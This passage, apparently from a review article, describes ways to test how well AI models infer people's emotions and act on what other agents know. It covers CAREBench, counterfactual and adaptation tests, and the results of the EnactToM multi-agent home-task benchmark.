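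| Infer its cause | She is hurt but not surprised. What did she expect of her friend? | Include causes that are possible but uncommon |
| Predict the effect of an intervention | How will she feel if someone convinces her that it was an accident? | Also change details that shouldn't matter |
| Answer a counterfactual | Given how she reacted, would she have been upset if her friend had kept quiet? | Use two women with the same reaction but different histories |
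| Adapt to one individual | She has forgiven this friend before. How will she react this time? | Score only the differences between people |

Some existing tests cover parts of this list. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) uses short stories with systematically varied appraisals, and asks language models to infer emotions from the situation and outcomes from emotions. *CAREBench* (2026) tests interventions by changing how a person appraises an event, then measuring whether a model's predicted emotions change in the same way as people's ratings.

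The changes matched best for how relevant an event was and whether it fitted the person's goals. Claude, GPT and Qwen matched people's ratings moderately to strongly for negative emotions and less closely for positive ones. Llama and PsyLLM predicted negative emotions reasonably well but responded noticeably less to the changes. Success at one task was a poor guide to success at the other, as in Li and colleagues' comparison of naming and explaining emotions.

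Counterfactuals are harder to score because nobody can observe how the same woman would have felt if her friend had kept quiet. Pearl's method uses what happened to infer the person's beliefs, wants and other circumstances, changes the one fact in question, and reruns the model with everything else held fixed. In a simulation, a researcher can make the same change for the simulated person and check the model's answer against the result. For real people, the only standard is usually what they or others think would have happened, which may be wrong.

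Testing adaptation requires several observations of the same person. Suppose people in general forgive this sort of betrayal half the time, and the agent gives this as much weight as four observations, two of people forgiving and two of people not forgiving. If the woman has forgiven all three earlier betrayals, the agent's estimate that she will forgive the next one is (2 + 3) / (4 + 3), or about 71%. The estimate would be 50% if the agent ignored her history and 100% if it ignored other people. A good test would check whether the agent raises its estimate by a sensible amount, and whether it lowers it again if she doesn't forgive the next betrayal.

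### Acting on what others know

An agent could pass all these tests when they are posed as questions and still fail to use the answers. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 tasks in simulated 3D homes. The agents, usually two or three, must move objects or open things, but they know different facts, can't all enter the same rooms and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent may know which cabinet to use, but only another can reach it.

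The tasks also differ in how deeply the agents must reason about knowledge. If one agent puts a bowl on a table and another has to confirm it, the second must know that the bowl is there. If a third has to check that the second knows, it must reason about the second agent's knowledge. To rule out failures caused by poor navigation, Juneja and colleagues first gave every agent all the private information and kept only the tasks the agents could then complete.

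The evaluation tested whether the agents completed each task and, in separate questions afterwards, whether they knew what the other agents knew. It covered 40 ordinary and 40 hard tasks, with three attempts at each. None of the seven language models completed any hard task on all three attempts, and their success rates on individual attempts ranged from 3.3% to 8.3%. Yet on average they answered 45.0% of the questions about each other's knowledge correctly. Gemini-Pro answered 63.3% correctly but succeeded on only 6.7% of attempts.

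On the ordinary tasks, however, Gemini-Pro succeeded on 39.2% of attempts but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly, so it was better at acting than at reporting. The results show that neither score can replace the other, but they don't establish how often models fail in ordinary homes. The hard tasks were hard by design, because the program that generated them worked mostly from examples that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek had failed. The strongest current models are also newer than those tested.

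Juneja and colleagues read 40 failures and attributed 37 to problems with who knew what. One agent opened a fridge as required but never told the others, who needed to know. In another case, the only agent that knew which table to use first messaged someone it couldn't reach, then sent irrelevant information to the partner it could reach. Agents also kept asking partners to act in rooms those partners weren't allowed to enter.

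Agents can make very similar mistakes in conversations about feelings. An agent may correctly infer that the woman is hurt because she thinks her friend betrayed her on purpose, know that it was an accident, and still offer only general sympathy. EnactToM doesn't include emotions, so it can't detect this failure. A test for it would give the agent a fact that matters to the person's appraisal, require it to infer that the person doesn't know that fact, and score whether the agent mentions it in time.
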